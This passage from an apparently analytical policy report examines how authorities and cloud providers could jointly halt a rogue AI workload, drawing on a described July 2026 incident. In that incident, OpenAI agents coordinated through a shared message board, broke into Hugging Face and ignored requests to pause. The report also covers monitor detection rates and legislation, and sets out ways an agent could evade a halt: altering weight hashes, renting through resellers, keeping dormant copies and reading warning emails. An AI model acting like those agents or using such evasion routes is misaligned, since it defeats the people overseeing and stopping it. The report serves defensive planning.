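Much of the delay came from each company having only some of the evidence. Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, but not which model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its part in the attack. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but as a customer worried about its own data. Three days later OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents'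 files and contacted the company again. Hugging Face replied that its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server.

Moore and Clayton found the same problem with phishing sites, and it would be worse with more companies involved. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises at the research institute RAND in which participants advised the US government during a simulated worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Attribution, or working out who or what was responsible, emerged as a key need.

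A team at OpenAI saw some of the behaviour in late May, and the staff on call on 27 June knew that agents were using the shared service as a message board. OpenAI acknowledges that it should have responded earlier to some of these signals. The agents were not a rogue deployment in METR's sense, because OpenAI had launched the runs and knew that they existed. Even so, the incident makes METR's finding less reassuring, because more than a thousand agents cooperated for days before anyone at OpenAI began the kind of investigation that METR expected a large rogue deployment not to withstand.

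Once OpenAI investigated, it began stopping the tests almost immediately, but it took longer to be sure that it had stopped everything. Staff reported the model family shut down after four days, the company gives a later date for ending all training and use of the main model, and the last known version was found after ten days. That version had little traffic and may have been harmless. OpenAI was looking for its own models on computing it controlled, with full access to its own records. An authority looking for copies at several providers would have none of these advantages at the start.

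#### Agents that others could not call off

The messages also give some idea of how agents work when nobody is in charge. One agent became an important coordinator after taking over from the agent that had started the board. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents whose records they sampled at random, 9 had at some point received work that originated with it. Stopping the coordinator would have left most of the other agents working, though without a useful organiser.

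Some agents refused to take part once they saw what was happening, and a few tried to obstruct the others, but this did not stop the attack. In one message quoted by OpenAI, an agent complained that another group was blocking its work and had ignored requests to pause. A halt that relies on persuading one copy to call off the rest would probably fail in the same way.

### Halting copies at many sites

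According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), no red button can switch off AI, because strong systems run on many computers at once. How much an authority can do without one depends on the kind of computers these systems run on.

Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute consider it relatively straightforward, technically, to shut down AI systems that are confined to data centres. They are unsure that any feasible method exists for shutting down a system that has spread to personal computers. In their ratings of the available tools, monitoring or restricting computing at the data-centre level faces no technological hurdles, while controls on consumer hardware lack even working prototypes.

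An authority has to find the machines before it can shut them down. Barnett and colleagues suggest methods such as tracing the AI system's network addresses. In their optimistic case, the system has reached a limited number of data centres that are easy to locate, but in the worst case, finding it is effectively impossible. They also suggest slowing its spread, partly through identity checks on customers of cloud and financial services.

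Personal computers are a more realistic place to redeploy a small model than a large one. A good gaming graphics card has about 24 GB of memory, so the 1 TB model would need at least 42 of them, and if they were in 42 different homes, ordinary internet connections would slow every answer. A model that fits on one card avoids this delay. If developers keep making small models more capable, consumer machines will matter more to a halt than they do now.

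Gruetzemacher sorts incidents by how much infrastructure an authority has to disrupt. A Class 0 response affects at most a single facility. Class 1 covers measures such as shutting down particular clusters or cloud regions and cutting parts of the network. Class 2 is the widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure, including electricity, and would probably harm billions of people by disrupting food, water and medical care.

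The July incident shows that the class depends on where the models run rather than where they act. The agents reached systems at several companies, but OpenAI stopped them without anyone having to close a cloud region. If other providers had held copies of the weights, the same behaviour could have called for a Class 1 response.

Gruetzemacher argues that once a system has left its first data centre, an authority is unlikely to find it in only two or three, so the necessary response jumps from one site to very many. That is plausible for a small model, which can run on eight accelerators rented almost anywhere. It is less convincing for a very large one, because few sites have enough free accelerators to run it. An authority may need to halt a system of that size at just four or five companies.

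He also distinguishes accidents from adversaries. If AI systems are interacting too fast for people to follow, automatic circuit breakers can disconnect them, much as stock exchanges suspend trading in a crash, and staff can restart them after a check. If an AI system is working against the halt, the measures need to stay in place until somebody has verified that the threat is gone. Otherwise, a dormant copy could restart when the authority relaxes them. Storing a copy takes so few resources that the authority can't count on outlasting it.

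If a dangerous system has already spread around the world, the remaining options are drastic. Vermeer's RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025) examines three: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse that would disable electronics over a wide area, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools that would fight the rogue system. He chose them because one country could in principle use them alone and at short notice. Barnett and colleagues also list electromagnetic weapons, cutting parts of the electricity grid, and cyber weapons, but only as subjects for research.

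Gruetzemacher builds on this work but disagrees with some of it. Vermeer considers a complete internet shutdown particularly difficult, but Gruetzemacher replies that partial disruption could be enough to hamper the system, though copies would probably continue to spread. One of Vermeer's AI tools would hunt down the rogue copies, and another would multiply quickly to compete with them for computing power. Gruetzemacher would use such tools mainly after other measures had contained the system, because the tools don't cut off the machines, networks and power it needs. He also warns that a hunting AI would probably have to be as unconstrained as its target, so the authority could then have two systems to stop.

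Gruetzemacher would let a government use the most destructive measures only if it had extremely high confidence that the threat was real and approval at the highest political level. In July 2026, two companies that were willing to cooperate needed four days after a public disclosure to establish whose models had attacked one of them. Reaching that level of confidence about a system that was trying to hide could take much longer, and the system could keep copying itself in the meantime.

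## What a joint halt by several providers would require

To halt an AI system that runs at several providers, an authority first has to find out which providers those are. The operator usually knows already and may be able to stop the system everywhere without asking any of the providers.

### The operator's own stop

In November 2026 OpenAI described a central system for stopping the models it uses in research. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system tracks every research job that needs model output, including agents in training and in tests, and can end that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

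OpenAI's Control Room can stop a job without switching off any machines. A job has to request each new piece of output from a model, and the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission. Once staff or an automatic monitor marks a job as stopped, its next request fails. The delay in stopping a job comes from a cache of permissions, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news article, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay.

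With Control Room, OpenAI has in effect built a shared dependency on purpose. Its jobs stop when their cached permissions expire, much as Railway's applications at AWS became unreachable when cached routes expired. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the models refuse all the jobs it covers, so an agent that disabled the system would also stop itself.

The 35 seconds are counted from the order to halt, and in July 2026 OpenAI took days to give that order. Axios reports that OpenAI staff must now pause a flagged job unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But when Anthropic tested its own monitors on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each, the monitors never caught half of the attacks and caught only 8 every time.

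Control Room also works only on jobs that request permission from it. It covers OpenAI's frontier research, while the company's public services have separate shutdown procedures. A stolen copy of the weights at another provider would have no connection to it. An operator's stop is also useless if the operator refuses to use it or an AI system has taken control of it.

Many operators have no central way to halt their agents. MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, sells a tool for this, Agent Kill Switch, which can halt a single request, one agent or a whole company account by blocking the credentials that agents need. It would presumably miss an account that an agent had opened elsewhere under another name, so someone would have to ask the providers to shut that account down.

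### Finding the workload at each provider

Suppose again that the translation company's AI agent keeps rebuilding the service, this time with copies of its own 1 TB model at AWS, at Google and in the company's building. Nobody at the company knows that the agent has also opened an account at a small GPU cloud in a former contractor's name. AWS notices the agent's behaviour one morning, and the company's managers agree that everything has to stop.

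AWS and the other providers can look for four kinds of clues that link accounts. Each kind misses some accounts and also flags some innocent customers.

| Clue | What links the accounts | What it misses | Whom it wrongly picks out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identity | The same name, owner, address or telephone number | Accounts under a false, stolen or subsidiary's name | Companies with similar names, and sister companies with unrelated services |
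| Payment | The same card, bank account or cryptocurrency wallet | A new card, or a reseller that pays the bill | Other customers of the same reseller |
| File fingerprints | The same weights or container images in storage | Encrypted files, and files with even one changed byte | Everybody who downloaded the same open-weight model |
| Traffic | Data moving from one account to another | Copies that went through a third company or came from a public site | Business partners and backup services |

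A file fingerprint, or hash, is a short number that software calculates from a file. Identical files always have the same hash, so two providers can compare files without exchanging them. But changing a single byte produces a completely different hash, and the agent could slightly change one of its 500 billion weights without affecting its translations.

Even a low error rate produces many wrong matches because providers have so many customers. Suppose Google has 2 million business customers, and a clue matches 90% of the agent's accounts but also 0.1% of everyone else's. The search then returns about 2,000 innocent customers. If Google also requires a second, independent clue with the same error rates, only about two innocent customers remain, but the chance of finding each of the agent's accounts falls to 81%. If the agent has one account at each of three providers, and all three require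 both clues, the chance of finding all three accounts is 0.81³, or 53%.

In the example, the company's name is enough to find the Google account. It doesn't help with the small cloud, and neither does the payment card, because the agent used a new one. AWS's traffic records show that about 1 TB went to an address at the small cloud four nights earlier. That is the size of the model, though the transfer could also have been an ordinary backup. If the agent had downloaded an open-weight model from a public site straight to the small cloud, AWS would have no record of it, and the joint halt would fail at this step.

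### Warning the others and choosing a time

AWS now has to tell Google and the small cloud without the agent finding out. Providers normally email a customer before or during a suspension, and this agent reads the company's mailbox, so AWS has to turn off its automatic notices. The company's managers also have to keep the plan out of their own email and chat. The safest channel is probably a telephone number that the providers exchanged and checked long before. But Smith and colleagues report that players in one of RAND's exercises expected a rogue AI agent to have probably compromised much of the world's telecommunications, and argued that responders would need a separate trusted system.

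Each additional provider makes the halt more complete but harder to keep secret. If each provider has a 5% chance of leaking the plan, perhaps through a support ticket that the agent can read, the chance of at least one leak is 23% with five providers and 64% with twenty. It makes sense to warn only the providers where the agent already has a site, and to tell the rest of the industry once the halt has begun.

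The providers then need to stop all the sites within a period shorter than the return time (R). Computer clocks agree to within a fraction of a second, so starting at the same time is technically easy. Approvals are harder, but each provider can get them in advance and schedule its commands to run at 14:00 without asking anyone again.

The providers also have to agree beforehand what to do if one of them withdraws shortly before the halt. If the others go ahead, the agent can keep running at that provider's site. If they wait, the agent has more time to discover the plan. Going ahead seems better when the site has only a few machines and no spare capacity. Waiting an hour may be worth the risk if the site has a copy of the weights and hundreds of free accelerators.

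### Stopping the sites and keeping them stopped

At 14:00 each provider should first cut the network, so that the agent's copies can no longer warn each other, send users to another site or upload their weights. This also gives investigators a few minutes to save the contents of the machines' memory, which stopping the machines would erase. The providers then stop the machines, revoke the credentials and suspend the accounts.

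A joint halt is most likely to fail at a small cloud provider. A young company may have only one engineer on call, while a hyperscaler has security staff on duty all night. If that engineer doesn't answer the phone, the agent will still have a copy of its model after the other providers have halted the workload, and it can start renting machines.

For as long as the halt lasts, every provider that rents out suitable machines has to refuse the agent. Once the halt has begun, it is no longer a secret, so the list of names, payment cards, addresses and file fingerprints can go to dozens of companies. But the agent learns from each refusal which of its identities no longer work. The agent can also rent through a broker or reseller, so that the provider sees only the middleman's name. Some hosts will ignore the list, as the companies that took in Kiwi Farms ignored the campaign against it.

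The company's staff have to unplug the cluster in their own building at 14:00. In a colocation hall, the landlord could cut the power instead, if the plan included the landlord and an employee was in the building. If the company resisted, the providers would need help from the police or a court.

AI chips that run only with a valid licence could extend a halt to such sites. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed them in 2024. The chips would stop working wherever they were if nobody renewed the licence. Axios reports that versions of the technology exist but would need hardening against attempts to get round them. Countries would also have to agree to build it into all cutting-edge chips. Chips already in use without it would keep running.

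### Deciding who may permit a restart

If each provider decides alone when to lift its part of the halt, the workload can restart as soon as the most lenient one does so. Requiring all of them to agree prevents this, but it lets a single overcautious provider keep a lawful business closed. If three providers must approve the translation company's restart, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing, the chance that at least one wrongly refuses is about 27%.

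The party that started the halt could decide when to end it, but that party has a reason not to admit a mistake. An outside panel with a deadline seems fairer. The panel could end the halt after three days unless it found good reason to continue, and engineers who had no part in the original decision could inspect the machines for it. The panel would need the power to extend the deadline for an AI system that was evading control, since a dormant copy can wait for the halt to end.

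Restarting can also do damage. OpenAI describes an incident in which a protective circuit breaker had paused part of the system that assigns machines to models. Other software kept queuing changes during the pause, based on outdated information. When the pause ended, the changes all ran at once and took several of the programs that run the models out of service. The disruption lasted about 30 minutes. The translation company could face a similar problem if a controller had queued requests for machines for three days. Its engineers should empty the queues, delete the agent's declarations and bring back one site before the others.

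### Customer-identity checks

Things would have gone better in the example if the small cloud had checked who its new customer was. Banks have to do this under know-your-customer rules. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government require something similar of companies that rent out computing. Providers would keep records and report high-risk customers. To spare customers who were not doing frontier work, the scheme would apply only above a threshold of computing power, which the government would adjust over time. That design suits a large training run, but the agent's 32 accelerators would very probably fall below the threshold.

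The US government proposed a broader rule in January 2024, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024). Before opening an account for a foreign customer, an American provider would have to collect the customer's name, address, email, telephone number and means of payment. The provider would also have to record the IP addresses from which the customer used the account, and identify anyone who owned at least 25% of the customer or had substantial control over it. It would have to keep these records for at least two years after the account closed, and make its foreign resellers run the same checks.

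These are most of the identity and payment clues that a joint halt needs. The proposal would also let providers share threat information with one another despite its limits on access to the records. The law firm WSGR notes that the Commerce Department could use its new powers to block particular customers or set conditions on their use of cloud services.

American customers are exempt, however. If the translation company and all its owners are American, AWS and Google would not have to keep any of these records about it. An agent that used a real American's stolen identity might also avoid the record-keeping, although providers would have to take reasonable care to verify the identity of a customer who claimed to be American. An agent that took over an existing account would benefit from its owner's clean record.

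The rule never took effect. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) based it on two executive orders, and President Trump revoked one of them, Executive Order 14110 on AI, in January 2025. AGORA still lists the rule as proposed. The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026) reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, planned to renew his call in December 2026 for the government to make cloud companies screen customers who develop AI and report suspicious behaviour. This suggests that the companies were not already required to do so.

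A different American rule did take effect on 19 November 2026. Until then, US export controls did not stop a data centre abroad from renting chips to a customer barred from buying them, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of processing performance. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The agent's 32 A100s would amount to a little over 1% of the threshold.

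The rule is a useful precedent because it adds up the capacity of "linked data centers" that share resources, balance workloads and copy data between them, so a customer can't get under the threshold by splitting its work among connected sites. To comply, companies also have to find out where their large customers are based. However, the rule is about exports and gives nobody a way to halt a workload.

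Nvidia may now know more about who rents accelerators than any single cloud provider does. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) describes a report that Nvidia asks smaller GPU clouds for their customers' names and the capacity each customer needs. Nvidia declined to comment. If the report is right, Nvidia could notice when the same customer rents from ten small clouds. The CMA could match customers across three hyperscalers only by demanding their records. But Nvidia gets the lists when it allocates chips, so they would not include an account that the agent opened after that.

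### Bodies that already share warnings

Many industries have an information sharing and analysis centre, through which companies warn one another about attacks. American banks set one up in 1999. Members often label a warning to show how widely it may be shared, and the strictest label limits it to the people who took part in the exchange. Providers could use these contacts and labels to coordinate a joint halt. However, the centres mostly circulate technical details such as the addresses of hostile servers. They don't usually name a member's customers, and they can't require anyone to act.

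Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In 2025 the six agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in AI models. The three hyperscalers among them therefore already have a way to exchange warnings about an AI system, but small GPU clouds, colocation landlords and chip makers were not part of that agreement.

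In November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising to share alerts about serious incidents. The Call sets no deadlines, according to The Next Web's article *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic signed, but Google, the United States and China did not. So AWS could not rely on the Call to get a warning to Google by 14:00.

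Technology companies also keep shared databases of fingerprints for images of child abuse and for terrorist propaganda. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, introduced in 2009, can recognise a known image despite small changes such as resizing. Model weights would need an equally tolerant fingerprint, but interpreting a match would be harder. A match with an image of child abuse is almost enough to act on, because hardly anybody may lawfully possess one. But thousands of customers may lawfully store the same open-weight model, and a tolerant fingerprint would also match all their adapted versions.

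The best precedent for keeping something stopped is the Conficker Working Group. Conficker was a worm, a self-spreading program that infected millions of Windows computers from late 2008. Each day the infected computers tried a new list of domain names, and the worm's creators could take control by registering one of them. Researchers worked out how the worm generated the names. Microsoft, security companies and the organisations that run domain endings then registered or blocked the names before the creators could use them.

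The authors responded with a version that generated 50,000 domain names a day across more than 100 countries' domain endings. The group recruited those countries' registries within weeks and largely kept up. It could afford to miss an occasional name, because each infected computer tried only 500 of them a day, and one overlooked name would have reached about 1% of the infected computers that day. But the new version could also pass instructions directly between infected computers, and the authors used this to send an update in April 2009. The group never managed to clean most of the infected computers.

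The response to the Conficker worm showed that competitors and registries in many countries can act together for months without a treaty. AWS and Google would lack two advantages that those responders had. The responders could calculate in advance every address the worm would use, but nobody can predict where an AI agent will open its next account. They were also blocking unused domain names, which harms almost nobody, while a cloud provider that suspends the wrong customer can close a business.

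### How attribution decided the response in RAND's exercise

RAND's four exercises had 50 players in total, 17 of them current or former US government officials. In the first half, a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had begun to take over factories.

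The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition, ideally including China. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while cooperating closely with it.

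Blaming the wrong party could leave a joint halt incomplete. If officials blamed China for something an AI system had done, they would not ask Chinese providers for help, and the system would keep every site it had there.

The players listed isolating data centres that might be compromised among the measures that made sense whoever was responsible. This supports halting first and investigating afterwards, at least for a single workload. Google can stop the agent's machines without knowing whether a criminal, a government or nobody is directing it. Knowing who is responsible matters more for deciding whom else to warn and when a restart would be safe.

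The players in a RAND exercise doubted that the US government could carry out a wide shutdown. They wanted a prepared plan, a way to coordinate with companies at short notice, and a back channel to China for this kind of emergency. RAND recruited the players from government and research organisations, so the exercise could not test whether cloud companies would cooperate. It also assumed that an AI system had already spread across the world, so it is better evidence of what officials would ask for than of how such an incident would develop.

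### Objections to a joint channel

Competitors that agree not to serve a particular customer may break competition law, since companies could use such an agreement to punish a customer or drive out a rival. The example carries this risk because AWS is asking Google to shut down a competitor to Google's own translation service. AWS could pass on only the facts and let Google decide under its own terms of service, but the decisions are hard to present as separate when both companies act at exactly 14:00. A government order would be a firmer legal basis for a joint halt.

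Lawyers can at least keep preparatory talks between providers within antitrust rules. *Cloud Reassurance Project* (Levite and Pendleton, 2023) describes a working group in which cloud providers met reinsurers and technology companies to discuss the risks of depending on cloud services. A law firm monitored the meetings for antitrust compliance. However, the group discussed risks in general, while a joint halt requires providers to talk about named customers.

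Those customers expect confidentiality, and many have it in their contracts. Providers can reduce what they reveal by using private set intersection. Each provider scrambles its customer list with a secret key and sends it to the other, which scrambles it again with its own key. The order of the keys makes no difference, so a customer on both lists produces the same scrambled entry, and neither provider can read the other's remaining entries. The basic method needs exact matches, so a missing "Ltd" would hide a shared customer unless the providers first wrote all the names in the same way.

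The providers' lawyers would worry more about liability. Google's terms may let it suspend a customer for what the customer does on Google's cloud, but perhaps not because AWS reports a problem. If AWS is wrong, the translation company could sue both. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, a 2015 US law, protected companies from lawsuits and antitrust claims when they shared technical details of cyber threats. Congress let it lapse in October 2025 and revived it only temporarily the next month. Even when fully in force, it protected companies much better for sharing a warning than for cutting off a customer. Lawmakers could protect providers that act in good faith, but a provider that risks nothing by halting a customer has less reason to check the evidence. Compensating wrongly halted customers from a common fund might keep providers careful without making them afraid to act.

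A halt can also harm people outside the dispute, such as the other customers of a platform like Railway. Levite and Pendleton cite a 2017 estimate by the insurance market Lloyd's of London that a much larger failure, a three-day cloud disruption, could cost North America, Britain and the EU as much as $53 billion. They also note that the Colonial Pipeline Company closed its fuel pipeline for nearly a week in 2021 after an attack on its billing system, partly because it didn't know how far the intruders had got. Providers that are unsure where a workload is will similarly be tempted to halt too much. This is a good argument for better identification of workloads, and for a rule that providers stop single accounts before whole services or regions.

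People could also abuse the channel deliberately. A government could use it to silence a newspaper, and a rival or a prankster could send a false report, as a Kiwi Farms member did to the Canadian police. The target can usually move to another host now, but a working joint channel would remove that protection. In two of RAND's exercises, players raised civil-rights concerns about fitting shutdown switches to many products. Providers could require evidence from two independent sources, restrict the channel to a short list of dangers, let the target appeal within a day and publish every use afterwards. These safeguards would probably stop pranksters, but they would do less against a government that controlled the appeal.

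A joint channel could spread one provider's honest mistake to others. If such a channel had automatically passed Google's suspension of Railway on to AWS, Railway would have had to recover its machines at two clouds.

Finally, whoever controls a channel that can stop everything can do so by accident. On 11 December 2024, all of OpenAI's services failed or slowed down badly for more than four hours after the company rolled out a routine monitoring change to all its clusters. An intruder in a channel connecting AWS, Google and Microsoft could do far more damage.

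Control Room's design would be a bad model for a joint halt. OpenAI can accept that its research stops whenever Control Room fails, but hospitals and banks can't accept their systems stopping whenever a channel between cloud companies fails. A failure of that channel should not change what is running. It is also safer for the channel to carry requests rather than commands, so that somebody at each provider has to check the evidence before acting.

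That check takes time, and even ten minutes for approval at each provider would be too slow to halt a workload with a warm standby like the one GeekyAnts built.

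## Legal powers to order providers to stop a workload

A provider that stops a workload because the law requires it has less to fear from a lawsuit than one that acts on a competitor's warning. But few governments have a power written specifically for ordering providers to stop a workload. How effective an order could be depends on whom it binds and what conditions must be met before it is issued. It also depends on whether one order can cover several providers and the operator's own site, and whether it forbids the operator to restart the workload elsewhere.

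### Alex Sobel's last-resort powers

The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend existing cyber rules to data centres and to companies that manage other firms' computers. In 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed a clause that would allow regulations giving a government minister "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of data centres or of AI systems they use or deploy. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that 11 MPs and the campaign group Control AI supported the clause.

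The clause's text, in UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), limits the powers to an "AI security or operational emergency". The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- Something has compromised the security or operation of one or more relevant computer systems.
- An AI system used or deployed by a data centre caused the compromise or contributed to it, whether or not the AI acted autonomously.
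- The compromise is reasonably likely to cause or contribute to large-scale disruption of essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

The minister would therefore have to wait until something had gone wrong. The clause also seems too narrow to help if somebody were developing superintelligent AI on British soil, although Control AI's founder, Andrea Miotti, said it would. It counts an AI system as "used or deployed" only if the system is available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to companies that run essential services. A training run is available to nobody, so it would probably not qualify, and neither would a hidden copy of an AI agent.

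The duties on data centres are broader than the trigger, because they cover sites that train AI as well as sites that run it. Regulations would have to make them install the equipment needed for a shutdown and provide a secure channel for the minister's orders. Data centres would also have to hold regular drills to check that they could receive an order safely and carry it out. A joint halt would need the same precautions. After a shutdown, a data centre would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before it could reopen.

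Breaking these rules would be a criminal offence. Regulations could let the minister close the premises or turn systems off directly if the minister reasonably believed an offence was under way or about to happen. The minister would then have to give written reasons and tell the company that it could apply to the High Court, which could confirm, change or cancel the requirements and order compensation. The clause provides no such appeal against the original shutdown order, although a company could presumably seek judicial review. It gives no rights to a customer whose workload stops. Within seven days of an order, the minister would have to report to Parliament and try to arrange a debate.

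One order could probably cover several data centres, but it might miss private sites. According to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026), the bill regulates medium and large data centres that serve other companies, but regulates those a company runs for itself only if they are very large. If the last-resort powers followed the same thresholds, they would not cover the translation company's own cluster. They would cover a colocation landlord, but it can't log in to its tenants' machines, so it could obey an order to stop one AI system only by cutting the power.

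The clause also doesn't forbid restarting the workload elsewhere. Its conditions for reopening apply to the data centre, not to the customer. If the minister closed a site in London, the operator could lawfully start the same workload in Manchester and run it until the minister issued another order.

### The Lords and the government's reply

The government did not endorse Sobel's clause. In February 2026, a minister had already resisted AI-specific amendments on incident reporting, arguing that the bill is "technology-agnostic" and that the government deals with AI risks mainly at the point of use (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*). MPs debated Sobel's clause on 16 June, but the bill went to the House of Lords without it.

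Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, took up the idea of a shutdown power in the Lords. The call there concerned powerful AI systems used in the UK, wherever they might run (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*). Clement-Jones also supported an amendment by Baroness Kidron that would have added AI products to the digital services the bill regulates (UK Parliament, 2026, *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee*). This approach focuses on the AI system rather than on the building, which was Sobel's starting point.

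The government rejected the proposal within about a week. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relays a BBC report, says the government did so because blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the same system stayed available or was developed elsewhere.

Ministers preferred more general powers. The bill already lets them give national-security directions to the companies it regulates, and by late August they had proposed another kind of direction, for risks that come from a supplier. The *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (UK Parliament, 2026) contains the proposal, which would let a minister order a company that provides an essential service to stop using, disable or remove a supplier's product, if the order was necessary and proportionate. The order could require action outside the UK, and the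 minister could forbid the company to reveal it.

That secrecy would be useful in a joint halt. But these directions bind the supplier's customers, and each must name the company it applies to. If a minister told a water company to stop using the translation service, the company would have to comply, but the service would keep running for everyone else.

In a catastrophe, ministers might not need the bill. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, they can make emergency regulations against a threat of serious damage to human welfare, which can include the disruption of communications. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case. Such regulations could probably authorise an order to close a data centre. But no data centre would have installed equipment or held drills for such an order, so carrying it out could take much longer than under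 Sobel's clause.

The bill's reporting rules might help an authority learn of a problem sooner. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) explains that companies would have to give a first notice within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident and a fuller report within 72 hours. The National Cyber Security Centre would receive both. Data centres and cloud providers would then have to tell the customers likely to have been harmed. If an AI agent had taken over the translation company's mailbox, the agent would receive the provider's notice to the company.

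The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. The Commons considered the Lords' changes on 24 November, and the Lords were due to consider the Commons' response on 7 December. The final Act is unlikely to include a shutdown clause, because the government opposes one and has the votes to remove it. In June, MPs voted 255 to 77 against a much milder proposal, which called for a strategy on reliance on foreign technology (Vaz, 2026, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*).

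### Workloads that continue outside the closed building

The government's objection is persuasive against any order that applies to a building or a country. Suppose the translation company has three equal sites, in London, Frankfurt and Virginia, each 70% busy. If a minister closes the London site, the other two can still meet 95% of demand. British users could keep using the service through Frankfurt, perhaps with a slight delay, unless internet companies also blocked its addresses. Closing the whole London data centre would harm its other tenants more than the translation company, because some of them would have no second site.

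An order that closes one site can stop the whole workload if that site holds something the others need. If the models behind the OpenAI incident of July 2026 had been running in London, for example, one British order could have stopped the agents everywhere.

A national power is also worth having as one part of a joint halt. If the American and German authorities closed the Virginia and Frankfurt sites but Britain had no power to act, the operator could keep the workload running in London. That gap would matter because Greater London is Europe's largest data-centre market, as Sobel pointed out in the debate recorded in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The government is right that a British power would often achieve little alone, but every country could use the same argument to avoid creating one.

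Other critics worry more about foreign governments and companies switching off services that Britain needs. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reports the argument that British firms should also rely less on foreign technology.

### California's vetoed shutdown duty

Two years earlier, in August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which did not become law. It would have applied to cloud providers and anyone else who operated a large computing cluster. When a customer used enough computing power to train one of the largest AI models, the operator would have had to check the customer's identity, keep records, and be able to promptly shut down all the resources the customer was using to train or run models.

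Before training a model that the bill covered, developers would also have needed the ability to stop the training, the model and its derivatives. This requirement would have applied only to copies under the developer's control, which excluded stolen copies.

SB 1047 was designed for frontier training runs, and its thresholds were very high. A cluster had to be capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, which takes roughly 25,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, depending on the numerical precision used. A covered model took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. A cluster at the threshold, working at 40% of its rated speed, would need about 29 days to perform that many operations. The 32 A100s that could run the translation company's rogue agent would need more than 300 years at full speed. A small cloud renting to that agent would not have been required to have a way to stop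 it.

The bill also created an ability to stop a workload but did not specify when anyone had to use it. California's attorney general could have sued over violations, but the bill did not provide for an emergency order covering several providers at once. A customer shut down at one cluster could have applied to another, which would have had to check the customer's identity but not whether the customer had just been shut down elsewhere.

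Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that a law based on the size and cost of models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The same criticism applies to the shutdown duty, since small workloads are the easiest to move.

### State laws in force and a federal proposal

Later state laws do not include the shutdown duty. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law also takes effect in January 2027. It will require annual independent audits from 2028,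 according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

These laws bind companies as developers of AI models. Google has duties under them because it develops Gemini, but not because it rents machines to other developers. The laws also do not set up a procedure for ordering a provider to stop a customer's workload. An incident report might prompt the authorities to look for another power to do so, but a workload with a return time (R) of two hours could move many times before a 72-hour deadline passed.

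Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a stronger federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block risky training. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they regulate.

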